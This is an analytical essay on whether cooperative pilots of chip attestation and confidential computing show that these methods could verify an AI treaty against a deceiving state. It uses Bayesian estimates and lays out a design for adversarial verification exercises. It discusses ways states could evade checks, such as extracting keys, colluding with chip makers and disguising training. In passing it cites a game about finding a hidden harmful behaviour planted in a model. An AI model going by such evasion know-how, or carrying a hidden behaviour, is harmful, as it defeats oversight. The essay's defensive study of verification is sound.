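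## Does a test with a willing operator count as evidence for a treaty?

Everyone who has run a governance prototype or pilot so far wanted it to work, but a treaty body would have to use the same methods on a state that might want to deceive it. A trial supports a claim only if its result would have been less likely had the claim been false. These trials are therefore evidence that the methods would work under a treaty only if their results would have been less likely had a deceptive state been able to defeat the methods.

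A test with a willing operator doesn't show that attestation can resist a hostile chip owner. When a willing operator runs the approved model, the signatures are valid and the hashes match. This would also happen if the method had a flaw that a hostile owner could exploit, because a willing operator doesn't look for flaws.

### How much a pass should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *P* be the probability, before the trial, that the method resists a hostile owner. Let *a* be the chance of a pass if it does, and *b* the chance of a pass if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability is:

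*P* × *a* ÷ (*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*)

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose *P* is 20%, and a trial with a willing operator passes 95% of the time if the method is sound and 90% if it isn't. The first rate is below 100% because even honest trials sometimes crash, and the second is lower still because sloppy engineering may also cause trouble in normal use. Suppose also that an adversarial test, in which skilled people try to cheat, passes 90% of the time if the method is sound and 20% if it isn't.

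- Willing operator: 0.20 × 0.95 ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 21%
- Adversarial test: 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.18 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 53%

| Assumed test | Passes if the method is sound | Passes if it is unsound | Probability after a pass, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing operator | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Weak attackers | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Strong attackers | 90% | 20% | 53% |
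| Two strong teams working independently | 81% | 4% | 84% |

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is about 1.06 for the willing operator and 4.5 for the strong attackers. On these numbers, it would take 28 independent cooperative trials to equal one adversarial pass. Real cooperative trials wouldn't be independent, because none of them includes an attacker.

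A starting probability of 20% is generous for today's chips, since researchers have already extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors with cheap equipment. That figure may suit a future design better. Someone who started at 2% would reach only about 8% after the strong attackers failed, and might reasonably suspect that the attackers were weaker than assumed.

The same cooperative trial can be strong evidence for a different claim, that a company's commercial model and an outsider's secret questions can run together on one confidential GPU. If that were impossible, the Gemini test would very probably have failed. Suppose someone initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true. If we assume the test had a 95% chance of passing if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false, its success raises that probability to about 90%.

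### What willing operators can show

A treaty also needs a method that runs on real models at a tolerable cost and that companies will accept. Trials with willing operators are a cheap way to check this. If a method fails these trials, there is no point in asking whether it could resist a state.

Acceptance may be the hardest of these to get. Trask and colleagues write that their framework succeeds only if separate organisations trust it enough to put their own confidential assets into it. By that standard, the Gemini test improved on the 2024 pilot, which used public stand-ins for confidential assets. They also point to MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for medical AI, which has evaluated encrypted imaging models inside the same Google system.

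Protecting secrets also matters to a treaty, because the inspected state may distrust the verifier. Cankaya assumes that the verifier may be a hostile state trying to steal the other side's weights, code and training data. A government that fears this won't admit inspectors unless it has seen a way to answer their questions without handing over its models. The trials offer one, but a pass is weaker evidence of secrecy than of feasibility, because a leak might go unnoticed while a model's failure to load would be obvious.

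The case is stronger for protection against accidents. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Much of that leakage could be accidental, so double-blind testing helps even if nobody has tried to break it.

Tests with a willing operator are also well suited to measuring false alarms, because every alarm in an honest run is false. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and wants tests that identify typical false positives and their sources. CENSUS, for example, found that its confidential VM crashed with a newer Nvidia driver. Under a treaty, a crash like that could look like a refusal to answer. But measuring the false alarm rate takes hundreds of runs, and the pilots reported one or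 two.

Gloria Z makes the most ambitious argument for the demonstrations, which is that companies selling private AI services have a financial reason to solve problems a treaty verifier would also face. These include models too large for a single TEE and software that outsiders must audit without learning trade secrets. There is some support for this argument, since Nvidia introduced encrypted links between eight Blackwell GPUs after customers complained.

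### Why the result may not carry over

In the pilots, a failure would have embarrassed all the participants, but a state that has decided to break a treaty gains if verification fails unnoticed.

A treaty verifier may also face parties that collude. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't do so, but Baker and colleagues assume that under a treaty, a government might direct the chip's designers, its manufacturers, the cloud companies and the users to work together against the verifier. A large share of the computer-security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally consider. Google held several of these roles in the Gemini test, but a test in which a company acts honestly doesn't show what would happen if it used those roles to cheat.

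Miles Brundage, AVERI's director, co-wrote both papers, and their assumptions differ because they are meant for different uses. A company that wants to keep its test scores credible has good reason to accept the first assumption, but a government deciding whether to limit its own AI programme would want the second.

Physical possession makes the difference larger. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

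- Commercial firms that want to avoid a rule would mostly attack software.
- Well-funded groups could also read keys from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage until a check fails.
- States could open chips and edit their circuits, or put a backdoor into a whole production run.

Ansari argues that even a state couldn't realistically open and edit thousands of chips one at a time. That difficulty would help protect rules that every chip enforces on itself, such as an off-switch, but it would protect attestation less, because one stolen key may be enough to sign reports for many machines. In any case, a test with a willing operator doesn't test the method against even the first tier.

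Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. The tests covered ten kinds of model in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested the software's accuracy when operators disguise training as something else, so treaty negotiators have no accuracy figure for that case.

Commercial demand may not close the gap because, as Gloria Z concedes, it gives companies little reason to resist a state. Their staff may delay updates, ignore revoked keys or replace a slow check with one that verifies nothing. She would look for this kind of complacency first if she were the attacker.

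Baker and colleagues found similar signs among chip makers. Hardware-security academics told them that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and Nvidia said at the time that it had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws. One expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. So customers will probably pay for attestation that is faster, covers more GPUs and is easier to check, but will pay much less for attestation that can withstand an attack by a national laboratory.

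### Where researchers come down

Most researchers who have considered using attestation in a treaty think it needs further work, though they disagree about what kind. Ansari rates attestation that resists a state as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. On that scale, none of the pilots counts as an early version of a treaty system. Ansari considers attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary use by industry, but only "applicable with caveats" for a treaty.

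O'Gara and colleagues agree that protection against tampering by states needs more research. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could get around verification built into chips or attached to them, though they say existing chips might turn out to be secure enough.

Cankaya would rather not depend on the answer, so his proposed system does not base trust on commercial TEEs. He made this choice because he doubts that rival states will trust vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. The system relies instead on guarded buildings, recorded network traffic and repeated calculations on equipment from both sides.

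Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that inspectors keep physical access to the chips. If verification can't provide assurance, the hardware stays switched off, and as a last resort the whole facility shuts down. Attestation is then needed only to let permitted work continue where a cautious inspector would otherwise cut the power. The treaty could survive unreliable attestation, but its members would lose much of the use of their data centres.

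How reliable the method has to be also depends on what a cheater would lose if caught. Cankaya uses a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in which a party cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose four times what it hoped to gain, any detection rate above 25% would be enough. An imperfect method can therefore be good enough, but someone has to know its detection rate, which can't be measured in a trial where nobody cheats.

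### A test that an unsound method would fail

In the earlier calculation, the adversarial test was informative because an unsound method had only a 20% chance of passing it. The aim of a good design is to push that figure down. One could work like this:

1. A referee chosen by both governments buys the servers. The inspectors pick them at random from ordinary stock, so that no chip maker can supply specially prepared ones.
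2. An independent team of attackers takes the servers away for several months. It controls the building, the host software and the power supply, and it may open the chips.
3. Other members of the team play the cloud company and the software vendor, and help it cheat. In some rounds, the referee also gives it a signing key, as if a government had forced a chip maker to cooperate.
4. Before each session, the referee secretly tells the attackers either to comply or to commit a violation, such as running a banned model. The inspectors don't know how many sessions contain one.
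5. The inspectors see only what a treaty would give them, and decide after each session whether to raise an alarm.
6. The referee publishes the share of violations they detected and the share of honest sessions in which they raised a false alarm.

The attackers should earn more for every violation that goes undetected, and the inspectors should lose something for every false alarm. Otherwise the attackers may stop at the first obstacle, and the inspectors could get a perfect detection rate by raising an alarm every time. Keeping the number of violations secret also helps, because inspectors who knew that half the sessions contained violations could adjust their guesses to match.

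Suppose the exercise has 200 sessions, 40 of them with violations. The inspectors catch 34 of the 40, which is 85%, and raise false alarms in 8 of the 160 honest sessions, which is 5%. In the exercise, 34 of their 42 alarms are correct. That sounds usable, but violations would probably be much rarer under a treaty. If 1 session in 1,000 contained one, then 100,000 checks would produce:

- Violations caught: 100 × 0.85 = 85
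- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

Only about one alarm in 60 would be genuine. A detection rate published without the false-alarm rate would hide this.

The 85% could also mislead if the attackers used five methods and the inspectors caught four every time but missed the fifth in all six sessions where it appeared. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse its attacks in secret on copies of the verification system. It would find the fifth method and use only that, so its chance of getting caught would be close to zero. The referee should therefore publish the results for each method separately. For the same reason, a second team with different skills would probably reveal more than another 200 sessions with the first.

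The choice of attackers also affects who will believe the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats independence as a core principle of audits and calls for conflicts of interest to be managed carefully. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, or attacks by intelligence agencies. The intelligence agencies probably have the best attackers, but an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret for later use, so other countries would have little reason to trust its report that a system was secure. To get around this, each government could have its own experts play the rival and attack the kind of machine the rival would own. Their government would trust the result even if others did not.

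Baker and colleagues note that open designs let experts find flaws but can also help a cheat, and they suggest making some details public while keeping others confidential. Testers could publish the detection and false-alarm rates without releasing the working attacks.

### Has anyone run one?

Nobody appears to have published an exercise of this kind by December 2026. Ansari cautions that classified or proprietary research could be ahead of the open literature, but secret results can't reassure a rival.

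The nearest thing to an adversarial test is the research that extracted keys from Intel processors. The researchers had custody of the machines and tried to cheat, but they had no inspectors working against them and no honest sessions for comparison. Their work therefore shows that an attack is possible, but it doesn't give a detection rate. The method also failed this test. Under the assumptions above, a failed adversarial test would lower the probability from 20% to about 3%, and a working attack is even stronger evidence about the processors it worked on.

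Other fields have run parts of the design:

- Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, set up a game in which one team trains two models that perform almost identically on harmless data. One has learned a hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team has to find it. This has the planted violation and the honest comparison, but it tests models and not the hardware under them.
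- CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which participants attacked AI agents. CAISI, a centre within NIST, worked on the resulting paper with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. The contest suggests that governments and companies will cooperate on organised attacks, though this one had nothing to do with chips.
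- *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to attack AI systems at leading companies. Its precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a team from the National Security Agency simulated attacks on US military networks and infrastructure with publicly available tools. Existing defences proved inadequate even against these fairly unsophisticated attacks.

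Lucid Computing's adversarial testbed is for devices that monitor hardware. Cankaya's system also relies on such devices, and he lists as an open question whether attackers could run undeclared work on monitored hardware at a significant scale and get the results out. He wants people to keep asking this at every stage, starting with the first prototype.

Baker and colleagues would put "world-class red teaming" after the first pilots and before manufacturers adopt a design. The order matters because hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after a chip is made. At their price of $30,000 per H100, a red team could destroy eight chips in testing for $240,000, while replacing four million insecure ones would cost $120 billion.
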